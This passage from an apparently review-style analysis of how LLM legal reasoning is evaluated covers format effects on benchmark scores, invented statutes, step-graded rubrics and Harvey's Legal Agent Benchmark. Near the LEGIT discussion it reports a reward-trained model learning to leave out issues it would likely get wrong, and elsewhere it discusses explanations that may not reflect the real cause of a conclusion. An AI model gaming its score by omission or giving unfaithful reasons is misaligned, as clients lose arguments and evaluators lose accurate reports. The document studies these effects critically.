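A useful control is to train another copy of the model on an equal amount of non-legal text. If that copy also gains 4 points on torts, the legal text contributed little that other text couldn't. If it gains only 1 point on torts and 1 on medicine, contract training taught something that the other text did not and that helps in both subjects, perhaps the habit of checking every condition. That would be real transfer from legal training and a reason to expect better results on untested legal work, but not evidence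 of a law-specific ability.

Researchers also need to check whether a score rose only because the model learned the answer format. Suppose an untrained model takes a test of 1,000 questions, and the scoring program can read only 600 of its answers, of which 420 are correct. After training, the program can read all 1,000 answers, and 700 are correct. The score has risen from 42% to 70%, but 70% of the readable answers were correct both times. This doesn't prove that the model learned no law, since the 600 may have been answers to easier questions. A better check is to show the untrained model the expected format, using two or three solved examples, before measuring its starting score.

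An experiment on one pair of legal subjects provides little evidence about law as a whole. A model might transfer skills between torts and contracts, which are both parts of private law, but not to criminal procedure. Twenty subtasks give 380 combinations of one training task and one test task. Researchers could run fewer tests by training a model on nineteen subtasks and testing it on the twentieth. Repeating this with each subtask held out would take twenty training runs, but a positive result would not show which of the nineteen had helped.

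### Legal instructions against general ones

Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) included the non-legal control in their experiment. For *LawInstruct*, they collected 58 legal datasets and wrote instructions for them, producing almost 12 million training examples from 17 jurisdictions in 24 languages. They used these examples for instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. They tuned models from Google's Flan-T5 family, which ranges from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and called the results FLawN-T5.

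The main results on *LegalBench* look impressive. The second-smallest model rose from about 30 to 45 points, and the 3-billion-parameter XL model rose from 50 to 58. But the training mixed legal examples with general ones on many other subjects. Niklaus and colleagues therefore also trained separate copies on legal examples alone, on general examples alone and on an equal mixture. These are the *LegalBench* scores:

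| Flan-T5 size | Before | Legal only | General only | Mixture | Mixture minus general only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 | −1.3 |
| Base | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 | +4.1 |
| XL | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 | +2.1 |
| XXL | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 | −0.4 |

General instructions alone produced most of the gain at every model size, and at two sizes they did slightly better than the mixture. Replacing half of the general examples with legal ones added about 1 point on average, but scores varied so much from task to task that differences this small could easily be chance. The result is what one would expect if legal reasoning is mostly ordinary reasoning, as Alexander and Sherwin argue. However, these models are very weak by current standards, and the tasks are mostly short classification or extraction questions.

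Three of the four models got worse after training on legal examples alone. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that wording was the cause, because their legal instructions differed from the general instructions Google had trained the models on. Results on contract review also suggest that wording matters. The training data included CUAD, a set of contracts marked up by lawyers, but in a form very unlike the *LegalBench* tasks from the same source. On those tasks, the tuned XL model did about 10 points worse than the original. It did better than the original on questions about merger agreements, for which the training and test instructions were much more alike. If the model had learned how to read contracts, the wording should have mattered less.

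The smallest model's scores show how large a format effect can be. It initially scored 0.3% on issue-spotting. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would earn about 50%, so the model must have almost never given a usable answer. After training on more legal text and on the mixture, it scored 52%, a gain of 51 points that brought it up to the level of guessing.

Niklaus and colleagues measured the 11-billion-parameter XXL model at 31 points before legal training and 60 after it. However, *LegalBench* had already reported a score of 60 for the same model without legal training, and compared with that score, the training produced no improvement. The two teams investigated the discrepancy together but could not find the cause, although a fault in converting the model between software systems is a possible explanation.

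Another comparison, by Niklaus and colleagues, comes close to testing transfer across jurisdictions. They trained a multilingual family of models either on the English part of their collection or on the whole collection, which covers 24 languages and includes much text about the law of countries such as Brazil, Switzerland and China. The additional languages made no significant difference to scores on the English-language *LegalBench*. However, most of these models scored near 50% on issue-spotting with either set of training data, so the test probably could not have detected a modest benefit.

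SaulLM-7B, a legal model that Colombo and colleagues released in the same year, also had uneven results. Niklaus and colleagues report that its legal training lowered its scores on tasks that require a conclusion. Colombo and colleagues attributed the drop to those tasks depending more on deduction than on knowledge of law.

### Reinforcement learning on legal tasks

Since 2025, many developers of legal models have added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) first trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning. The training data consisted of 2.73 million examples from Chinese judicial documents and 35,965 from case law, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

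On ChJGBench, a test built from 3,462 real Chinese cases, training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 64 to 78 out of 100. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 75. Most of the gain came from training on worked examples. Reinforcement learning added about 1 point after that, and about 3 points when used alone. These results are good evidence that a small model can learn a set of Chinese judicial tasks very well.

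The experiments by Hu, Xiao and colleagues are much weaker evidence of transfer, because none of their nine training set-ups replaced the legal examples with an equal amount of non-legal text. The trained models also improved on three American tasks from *LegalBench*, but the training data covered both Chinese and American law, so this does not show that learning Chinese law helps with American law. A direct test would have been to train one copy of the model on the Chinese examples and another on the American ones, then test both copies on both legal systems.

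The American gains are also less reliable than they look. On one task, judging whether a court relied on statistical evidence, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 96.4%. Every accuracy reported for this task is a multiple of 1/55, so the test probably has 55 questions and the model got five more of them right.

On another task, calculating the tax someone owes, the model's error fell from 8.1 to 1.8. An earlier study by some of the same researchers measured error on this task as the squared difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted amounts. If the newer study uses the same measure, an answer that the program reads as zero when the tax is $10,000 adds about 85 to the total, while an answer wrong by a factor of two adds only about 0.5. An average error of 8.1 could result from one unreadable answer in ten, even if all the others were perfect. Unreadable answers may be why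 GPT-5.1 had an error of 7.1 while the older DeepSeek-R1 had one of only 0.25, since a difference in skill at tax arithmetic is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues used six extra rewards in training, four of them for format, such as valid tags and the correct citation style. According to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), another Chinese legal model, Unilaw-R1, was also rewarded for both format and accuracy. Rewarding format makes sense for a product, since a court's software must be able to read the output, but it makes the gains harder to interpret as gains in legal ability.

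Llama-3.1-8B's results give a rough idea of how much a skill can depend on the test. Its score for naming the criminal charge that fits a set of facts rose from 22 to 89 on ChJGBench but only from 22 to 29 on LawBench. The trained Qwen3-8B also scored lower on LawBench's version than on ChJGBench's, but it still reached 67. Llama's score for naming the right article of law on LawBench rose from 6 to 77. The charge depends largely on the article, so a model that had learned to connect facts with the law should have improved at both. Llama may have named the charges in a form that LawBench did not accept, or it may have learned the two subtasks separately, and finding out which would require checking its answers.

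Other studies of reinforcement learning include tests on separate benchmarks. *LegalΔ* (2025) used Chinese criminal judgments and exam questions for training, and *LRAS* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Both used DiscLaw, another Chinese benchmark, to test whether the improvement generalized. A separate benchmark is a better test than new questions from the same source, but it can still contain kinds of tasks the model was trained on. Because DiscLaw is also Chinese, it can't separate legal skill from knowledge of Chinese law.

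Some models are trained for a single subtask. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) scored 61% on legal calculations, while a general reasoning model of the same size scored 19%. This shows that a small model can learn this kind of calculation, but not whether learning it helps with other tasks.

None of the training experiments described here used a frontier model. Hu, Xiao and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try their method on larger models. This matters because a small model has much more to learn. Training on contracts might teach an 8-billion-parameter model to check every condition in a clause, while a frontier model probably does so already and might gain only knowledge about contracts. But a frontier model might transfer more of what it learns if it is better at seeing what two problems have in common. Its developer could find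 out by training one copy without a few kinds of legal work and then testing that copy on them.

### What general reasoning training did for law

If legal reasoning is ordinary reasoning applied to legal materials, training in mathematics and programming should help with law. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on ten Chinese and seven English legal tasks. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview, did clearly better overall than the rest. But two other reasoning models, from Alibaba and Zhipu AI, scored well below those two, so reasoning at length was not enough by itself to match them.

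DeepSeek-R1 had outdated or missing legal knowledge, misunderstood issues and invented facts. Practice in mathematics would do little to supply the missing legal knowledge. All nine models are now old. They also differed in much more than their reasoning training, so this comparison can't show what effect that training had.

DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because the company built R1 by giving the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 extensive training in reasoning. On LexGenius, the Chinese multiple-choice test, Liu and colleagues measured 64.5% for R1 and 64.2% for V3. R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on questions about applying the law. The two models' other training also differed, but a large benefit from reasoning training should still have been visible, unless most of the questions depend on knowing Chinese law.

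Other general improvements in language models have clearly helped with legal tasks. On ChJGBench, Qwen3-8B scored 64 without additional training, while two specialized Chinese legal models built on older base models scored 37 and 45. Hu, Xiao and colleagues conclude that legal training may not be enough if the base model reasons and follows instructions poorly. A law firm choosing a system therefore can't assume that a specialized legal model knows more law than a newer general one.

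### Qwen3-8B's gain of 29 points

LexGenius also includes a training experiment, in which Liu and colleagues set aside 64 questions for each of the twenty abilities, 1,280 in all, and trained four small models on the remaining 7,105. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 56.8% after fine-tuning (here, further training on questions with their answers) and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning.

The same paper's main results, however, give the untrained Qwen3-8B a score of 55.9%:

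| Model | Start of the training experiment | After fine-tuning | Untrained, in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.5% | 51.5% | 47.6% |

The training experiment used only 1,280 questions from the test, while the main results cover all of it. A sample of that size has a margin of error of less than 3 points, so the difference in coverage can't explain a gap of 28 points. Compared with the main results, two models improved after fine-tuning and two got worse, and the average change was close to zero.

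Liu and colleagues do not explain the low starting scores. The most likely cause is answer format. Qwen3 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, while Qwen2.5 models don't. If the scoring program accepted only a single letter, or cut the reply off early, it would have missed many of the Qwen3 models' answers. Both Qwen3 models had an unusually low starting score, but neither Qwen2.5 model did. On the questions about legal language, Qwen3-8B started at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although it scored 63% on that dimension in the main results. If format was the cause, fine-tuning would have taught the model to reply with a letter. Counting the readable replies before and after training would test this explanation.

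The training and test questions came from the same pool and covered the same twenty abilities, so even a real gain would have shown only that practice on this exam improves results on it. It would not have been evidence of transfer between legal subtasks.

The scores by dimension are also little evidence that such practice builds legal skill. On applying the law, the four models averaged about 40% in the main results, before fine-tuning, and 32% after it. On ethics, the average rose from 61% to 65%. An LLM wrote the ethics questions, so the training may have taught the models what correct answers to LLM-written questions tend to look like. The drop on legal application is harder to explain, but it occurred in all four models.

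### Statutes that no model has read

A model tested on real statutes may have already memorized them. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on nine sections of the American tax code. GPT-3 correctly identified eight of the nine sections from their text. It also answered up to 71% of the yes-or-no tax questions correctly, but nobody could tell how much memorization had raised or lowered that score.

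They therefore wrote a program that generates statutes using nonsense words. One of them defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or "frestes". When asked whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 answered that it did. The correct answer is no, because portles come under subsection (c).

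GPT-3 answered 78% of questions about the simplest statutes correctly; guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy fell to about 70% when each term had three or four alternatives instead of two. Blair-Stanek and colleagues also wrote every statute as a list of plain numbered sentences with the same content. GPT-3 answered 6,537 of 9,000 questions correctly in the statutory form and 6,562 in the plain one, so the layout of the statutes does not explain its errors.

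The wording of the question mattered much more. Accuracy ranged from 77% for "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" to 52% for a version that asked whether she was a rolang "as per" that section. Nearly all the errors were answers that a provision applied when it did not. When the prompt included two solved examples, accuracy on the simplest statutes rose from 78% to 100%, so part of the original failure was probably a misreading of "applicable". Even with the examples, GPT-3 reached only 81% on the most complex statutes in that test.

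GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the invented statutes it was tested on contained no exceptions, vague terms or conflicts between rules. Newer tests are harder. *Confidently Wrong* also used an invented statute, and leading models failed on its nested exceptions. Real statutes contain many such exceptions, so these failures matter in practice even if a model handles unfamiliar words easily.

Success on an invented statute is good evidence that a model can apply a rule it has never seen, which lawyers must do whenever a legislature passes a new law. It also rules out the possibility that the model remembered the answer. But the testers have already found the rule, stated the facts and removed any doubt about what the words mean. To interpret "ordinary wear", the tenant's lawyer has to consider earlier decisions and what people expect of a carpet. An invented term like "portles" has no earlier decisions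 or common expectations to consult. Someone with no legal training could solve the puzzle, so a high score is not evidence of a specifically legal ability.

Researchers would learn more about transfer from invented law if they tested models on it before and after training. They could write a short legal code for an imaginary country, with exceptions, a few vague terms and some decided cases, and give it to three copies of a model. One copy would have trained on real contract law, one on an equal amount of non-legal text, and one would have no further training. If the copy trained on contracts did best, its advantage would have to come from something it had learned about working with rules and cases in general, because it could not have remembered the code.

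## Answers scored step by step

Some researchers grade the steps of each answer as well as its conclusion. Their work is most relevant to the integrated claim, that a model can combine legal subtasks in a whole piece of work. If a model tells the tenant that she has lost her deposit, the grader checks whether the model found the thirty-day rule, counted the days correctly and applied the rule.

### Seven scores for a Chinese tort case

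*LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the analysis of a Chinese tort case into steps chosen partly on the advice of judges and lawyers. The model identifies the parties, the type of dispute and the relevant statutes. It decides whether each defendant is liable by considering conduct, harm, causation and fault. It then calculates the total loss, divides responsibility and summarizes the judgment.

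They gave eight models the facts and claims from 1,000 real cases, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the courts' on seven points. Two people reviewed 300 of GPT-4o's ratings and judged about 95% of them correct. These are the scores, in percent:

| Step | All eight models, unguided | DeepSeek-R1, unguided | DeepSeek-R1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 96 to 98 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Defendant | 85 to 89 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
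| Type of dispute | 3 to 35 | 28.7 | 58.4 |
| Statutes | 7 to 31 | 12.5 | 44.3 |
| Liability | 13 to 26 | 23.3 | 41.7 |
| Total damages | 14 to 23 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Judgment | 12 to 28 | 27.9 | 42.9 |

Naming the parties takes little more than careful reading, but it seems to account for a third of the available points. DeepSeek-R1's unguided total was 45%, and it would have been about 21% without the two scores for naming the parties.

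In the guided version, the models were prompted to work through the LexChain steps, and every model's total score rose. Part of the gain probably came from telling the models what to write down. Without guidance, Qwen-3-8B scored 31% on statutes, compared with 12% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. With guidance, R1 scored slightly higher than Qwen, so it had evidently learned more law than its unguided answers contained.

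The seven scores also leave out some of the most important reasoning. Causation and fault aren't scored separately, so a low liability score doesn't show which of them the model got wrong.

### Issue trees from Korean judgments

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* presents LEGIT, a test in which the steps differ from case to case, whereas *LexChain* uses the same steps for every case. An LLM turned Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees, with the plaintiff's claim at the top and the arguments it depends on below. In one case, a family's insurance claim depends on whether a death was accidental, which depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. The researchers checked and corrected the 300 trees they used for testing.

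The model receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the court's order. It earns five points for the right order, up to two for raising the issues in the tree, and up to three for deciding them as the court did. Of the twelve models tested, all now old, GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 5.71 out of 10.

Models often missed the detailed issues low in the tree, but when they did raise one, they decided it more accurately than the broad issues near the top. One possible reason is that they raised only the easier details.

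Two groups of Korean lawyers graded the same 44 answers and agreed closely, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the stronger LLM graders and the lawyers was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74. These LLMs tended to grade too generously because they accepted a similar legal concept in place of the right one.

### American opinions graded by lawyers

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) set a much longer task. Five AI agents received the background and facts of American appeals and the side to support, then wrote the entire reasoning section of a court opinion. Lawyers and paralegals scored each answer from 0 to 4 on three criteria. These have the same names as the criteria in *LegalScope* (citation relevance, constraint extraction and argument validity), but here constraint extraction means identifying the conditions that must hold before a cited rule applies,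 and a valid argument must show that those conditions are met.

The agents could find the original opinions online, so the researchers also removed a fact from some cases and asked for a new argument that did not rely on it. GPT-4o with its Deep Research tool received these average scores:

| Version of the task | Citations | Conditions | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, court's side | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
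| Most important fact removed | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Least important fact removed | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Original facts, opposite side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues expected that removing a crucial fact would force the model to build a different argument, while removing a trivial one would change little. But scores fell nearly as much when the trivial fact was removed. The drop may therefore come from the new instructions, which also told the model not to reuse the court's method, or from chance, since the samples were small. The paper reports 50 answers for the opposite side, for example, but its percentages fit a group of only 12.

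It is also hard to tell which step was weakest, because the steps are scored by different standards. An answer can earn 3 points for citations even if about half the cases it cites are only remotely relevant, but it needs mostly valid arguments on every condition to earn 3 for arguments. So GPT-4o's higher score for citations does not show that it cited better than it argued.

An early omission can spoil the later steps of an answer. In one case, OpenAI's o3 discussed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable. It had missed that such a judgment generally can't be appealed, so the court had no reason to decide that question.

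Han and colleagues also tried LLMs as graders, with poor results. Claude 3.7's scores for argument validity correlated at 0.81 with the human scores when GPT-4o argued the opposite side, but at zero on the original task. The graders in *LexChain* and LEGIT did better, probably because they could compare each answer with the court's findings, whereas those in *CourtReasoner* had only a general rubric.

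### Where the failures concentrate

*PLawBench* gives the clearest recent breakdown by step. It tested 24 models on 750 Chinese case analyses, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, and scored four parts of each answer. All 24 models scored lowest on statutes. These are five of them:

| Model | Facts | Conclusion | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
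| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 69.9% | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 72.0% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86.2% | 66.8% | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.9% | 63.3% | 53.4% | 21.6% |

Common mistakes included leaving out the main statute and citing a repealed version. The high scores for facts are less impressive because the prompt had already stated the facts.

Simulated trials give a similar result. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) had 17 agents each play the judge, while other LLMs played the parties and lawyers. In civil cases, GPT-4o scored 87% for carrying out the stages of the hearing, 50% for its reasoning, 29% for the judgment and 14% for citing the right law.

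A small test of human rights law seems to contradict this. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored 72% to 77% on recalling the rule, 47% to 71% on identifying the issue and only 18% to 24% on applying the rules.

The format probably explains most of the difference. The human rights test lets models choose a rule from a list, while the Chinese tests require them to produce the right article themselves. In the human rights test's "application" questions, models must rank rules by authority and relevance, with a strict pass mark. This is quite different from what lawyers mean by applying law to facts. When human rights experts reviewed these questions, only 63% of their ratings were favorable.

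The studies agree that models handle facts well when the facts are already stated, but often fail to cite the exact law when they have to supply it. They disagree on how hard it is for models to apply the law, partly because each study measures this differently. A model that could search a statute database might do much better on the step that looks weakest in the Chinese results.

### Supplying the right answer to one step

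A low score for a step doesn't show how much that step harms the conclusion. Researchers can measure this with a substitution test, in which they give the model the correct output of that step and see how much the final result improves.

Suppose a model reaches the right conclusion in 45% of 200 deposit disputes. When testers add the correct rule to the prompt, it gets 70% right. When they instead organize the facts into a dated list, it gets 50% right.

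| Help given | Right conclusions | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of 200 | |
| Correct rule | 140 of 200 | 50 |
| Organized facts | 100 of 200 | 10 |

The missing rule was a major obstacle, since the model could often reach the right conclusion once it had the rule. Even with the rule, it got 60 disputes wrong, so finding the rule was not its only problem. The gain from organized facts might be due to chance. If 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, as large as the gain. Even a true gain of zero would not show that the facts are unimportant, because the model may already organize them well.

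Testers should also supply the rule and the organized facts together. If the gains simply added up, the model would get 75% right. Suppose it gets 90% right. Organized facts then add 20 points when the model has the rule and only 5 when it doesn't. That would show that the model can combine a rule and a set of facts it is given, but not that it can carry its own findings from one step to the next.

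The closest legal example is LEGIT, which gave three models the statutes and leading cases that the court had cited. Their scores rose by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 10. Even with the right law, the models failed at a good deal of the task, since none had scored above 5.71 without help and so none could have scored much above 7 with it.

Supplying the law also helps a model spot the issue. A model given a statute on fraudulent transfers, for example, can infer that the case is about a fraudulent transfer. This may be why the models improved at raising issues as well as at deciding them.

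A second experiment in the same study shows why a substitution test needs a control. The researchers replaced the correct citations with keyword search results, which included only about 4% of the authorities the court had used. Scores still rose by about 0.4 points, between a third and two-thirds of the gain from the correct citations. The researchers suggest that seeing any relevant law prompts the models to reason more like lawyers. Some of the results that didn't match the court's citations may also have stated the right law, because Korean courts cite many different decisions for the same rule.

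In the deposit example, the control would be a real but irrelevant rule of about the same length. If adding the irrelevant rule raised the result from 45% to 55%, only 15 of the 25 points would be due to having the correct rule.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

All of these scores are for text the model wrote, and a written explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. A model might decide for the tenant because tenants won most of the similar cases in its training data, then write a paragraph about the thirty-day deadline. That paragraph could earn full marks without having affected the conclusion.

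In *CourtReasoner*, the model's reasons did not determine its conclusion, because the prompt assigned it a side. GPT-4o could write an opinion for either party, though its opinions for the party that had lost were worse.

The results in *PLawBench* also suggest that one model can cite statutes much better than another but reach only slightly better conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19 points higher than GPT-5 on statutes but only 3 points higher on conclusions. This evidence is indirect, since a model can use a rule correctly without citing its number.

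A more direct test would add a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a note that a senior partner expects the tenant to lose. If the model then changed its conclusion but cited only the deadline as its reason, its explanation would leave out the real cause. For an agent, testers could also compare the explanation with the record of the searches the agent ran and the files it opened.

A lawyer could reply that legal work is judged by its stated reasons anyway. A judge may decide on a hunch and find the reasons afterward, but a higher court reviews the written opinion, not the hunch. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that a judge's AI assistant must cite real law and draw sound inferences from it to convince the public. On this view, stage scores measure something valuable even if they show nothing about how the model works, because a letter that cites a repealed statute is defective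 however it was produced.

This is a good reply when someone is going to check the letter, but a much weaker defense of general legal capability, which concerns untested cases. If the model's stated reasons did not produce its conclusion, good reasons in this dispute are little evidence that it will change its conclusion when the facts change.

### Lawyers who skip steps

Another objection is that experts, like the experienced lawyer Schauer and Spellman describe, don't follow a fixed sequence of steps. Han and colleagues note that even a written opinion may repeat the same steps for each legal doctrine.

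Some rubrics can penalize a sound argument for its order. *PLawBench* gives credit for reasoning only when the answer follows the correct logical order, and it lists "incorrect reasoning order" among the errors of all six models it examined closely. Some of those answers may have been sound arguments in an unusual order. *PLawBench* also reports that scores fell on tasks graded in sequence, by more than 6 points for some leading models, but these tasks involve its more complicated cases, which may explain the drop.

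The order of some steps has a legal basis. A court can't divide responsibility for a loss before deciding who is liable, so *LexChain* is right to connect those steps. Even there, a lawyer may write an argument in a different order from the one in which they thought of it, and a rubric for written answers only needs to assess the written order.

LEGIT accepts any order, but it can penalize brevity. Suppose the tree for the deposit case has three issues below the main claim: the late list, the carpet and the cleaning clause. A lawyer who correctly argues that the late list alone wins the whole case, and mentions nothing else, gets 5 points for the result and about 1.7 for the one issue, or 6.7 out of 10, even though that answer might be all the tenant needs. Researchers could find out how often a rubric penalizes good work by having experienced lawyers answer the same cases and grading their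 answers by the same rules.

### What stage scores can show about coordination

Since separate averages for each step can't establish coordination, researchers need to link the scores within each case.

LEGIT does this by comparing each broad issue with the smaller ones beneath it. Models did even worse on the broad issue when they had decided the smaller ones wrongly than when they had missed them. One would expect this if the models build their conclusions from the smaller findings, although the difficulty of the cases may explain part of it.

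Jia and colleagues go further and claim that following the procedure is necessary for an accurate judgment. In their simulated trials, this is partly true by design, since an agent that never finishes the hearing can't deliver a judgment. DeepSeek-R1 almost never finished a criminal trial, and it named the right charge in only 1.4% of cases. But models that followed the procedure more fully did not reliably get better results. Gemma 3 27B had the highest score for completing the stages of criminal trials, at 60%, and named the right charge in 49% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 42% on the stages and named the right charge in 77%.

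The best evidence that the steps affect the conclusion comes from a training experiment with LEGIT. The researchers trained two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They rewarded one only for predicting the court's order, and the other for the issues as well. The average LEGIT score rose from 4.02 to 4.31 for the first copy and to 4.77 for the second. The second copy also predicted the court's order more accurately than the first.

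That result suggests that learning to decide the smaller issues helped the model reach the right conclusion. But the second copy received more detailed feedback on every answer, which can itself make training more effective, and the researchers ran each version only once. The second copy also raised fewer issues than the untrained model. It had apparently learned to leave out points it was likely to get wrong, which improves a score but could mean omitting a client's best argument.

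## Complete assignments and use in practice

Tests that grade an answer step by step usually state the facts in the prompt, and often the issue too, whereas a practicing lawyer has to find both in a folder of files. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026, is the largest public test of such work. It bears on the integrated claim because the agent must finish a whole piece of work, and on the broad claim because the assignments come from 24 practice areas.

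### An acquisition with nine planted issues

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks with more than 75,000 grading criteria, about 60 per task. Each task has a set of files and an instruction of about fifty words, written the way a partner would brief a junior lawyer. The agent must produce a finished document, such as a memo, and gets credit only if the document meets every criterion.

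One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights when the company changes hands. The agent has to find these clauses, judge how much each one threatens the deal, recommend what to do and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The task's folder holds eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

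Harvey planted nine legal issues in these files and wrote 57 criteria. Each issue has between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion is whether the agent notes in the memo that an exclusive license becomes non-exclusive after the sale. Others require the agent to combine information from several contracts, for example by adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling conflicting definitions of "change of control". An agent that overlooks one contract will probably get the total wrong, so these criteria test connected steps, unlike separate questions.

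Harvey sells AI to law firms. The legal news site LawNext puts Harvey's valuation at $11 billion and points out that the company and its research partners decided what counts as good legal work. Harvey may also benefit from low scores for general-purpose models, because it sells software built around them. It based the tasks on real client matters but produced them in quantity with a system that generates documents and scenarios, so the files may be tidier than a real client's. Harvey has published the tasks and criteria, so other lawyers can check them.

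### Why the scores from different versions don't compare

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) published the first results three weeks after the launch, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. They tested models on tasks that Harvey had kept private, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 7.1%. On November 19, 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reported that Gemini 4 Argon had met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of 120 private tasks.

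The best score nearly quadrupled in six months, but the test also changed. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet and replaced a source document that did not match its task. A single impossible criterion makes a task impossible, so if the 17 belonged to different tasks, no model could have completed more than 103 of the 120. Vals AI also repaired the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and collects its work. In the earlier version, a run ended if the model stopped without formally signaling that it had finished. Some finished documents may never have reached the judges because the model had saved them in a folder whose name the tools did not recognize.

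Other organizations have run LAB in their own ways. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses its own harness. The first version of its benchmark, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), used one model as judge and accepted a document only if it had the exact file name requested. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three judges and gives no credit for a task if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* covers 1,749 public tasks, including contract work for in-house legal departments. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran several models on the original public tasks, with and without a harness they designed.

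| Results | Tasks | Model judges | Best all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May | Private | Several, averaged | 7.1% |
| Geng and Liu, June | 1,251 public | One | 12.0% |
| Artificial Analysis, July | 120 private | One | 14.2% |
| Vals AI, November | 120 private, corrected | Two | 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | 120 private, corrected | Three, plus a hallucination check | 20.8% |
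| Mercor | 1,749 public | One | 27.4% |

Differences between scores in different rows cannot be used to measure progress. Comparisons within a row are safer, and they show some progress. In the November results from Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed 7.1% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, completed 16.3%.

### From 96.3% of criteria to 27.1% of tasks

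Suppose the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, like the public ones, and that failures are independent. Gemini 4 Argon's chance of completing a task would then be

$$0.963^{60}\approx0.10$$

The model actually completed 27% of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some of them. Across 120 tasks, it would have failed about 266 of 7,200 criteria. If all of those failures were in the roughly 87 incomplete tasks, each incomplete document missed about three of its 60 criteria on average.

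Failures cluster much more strongly in the public tasks. Geng and Liu found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, met 82.8% of the criteria and completed 11.8% of the tasks. If its failures on different criteria had been independent, it would have completed about one task in 80,000.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce clustering, as with the deposit disputes, so clustering alone does not show that the model coordinates its steps. For example, a model that met 99% of the criteria in half the tasks and 93.6% in the other half, with independent failures in both halves, would average 96.3% and complete 28% of the tasks.

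Differences in rubric length would also contribute. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, a model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would complete about 18% of the tasks. Some criteria are also met or missed together. In the Crestview task, an agent that never finds a clause can't state its severity, the money at stake or the right response, so it may miss six criteria through one oversight. If the model failed criteria only by missing whole issues, and missed 3.7% of issues, it would complete about 71% of tasks with nine issues.

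A better test of coordination is to change one fact and see whether the rest of the work changes with it, but none of these LAB results includes one. For example, deleting the change-of-control clause from one Crestview contract should lower the total exposure and shorten the list of consents.

Completed assignments are still direct evidence for part of the integrated claim. For each task it completes, an agent has found the facts, used them and written a document that satisfies the graders. But an agent that completes 27% of these tasks does not complete most of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will complete.

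### Whether performance holds across practice areas

Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three groups of equal size and found that a different model led in each. GPT-5.5 led in regulated industries and emerging companies, Claude Opus 4.7 in corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and private clients. The researchers concluded that no single model is best for all legal work.

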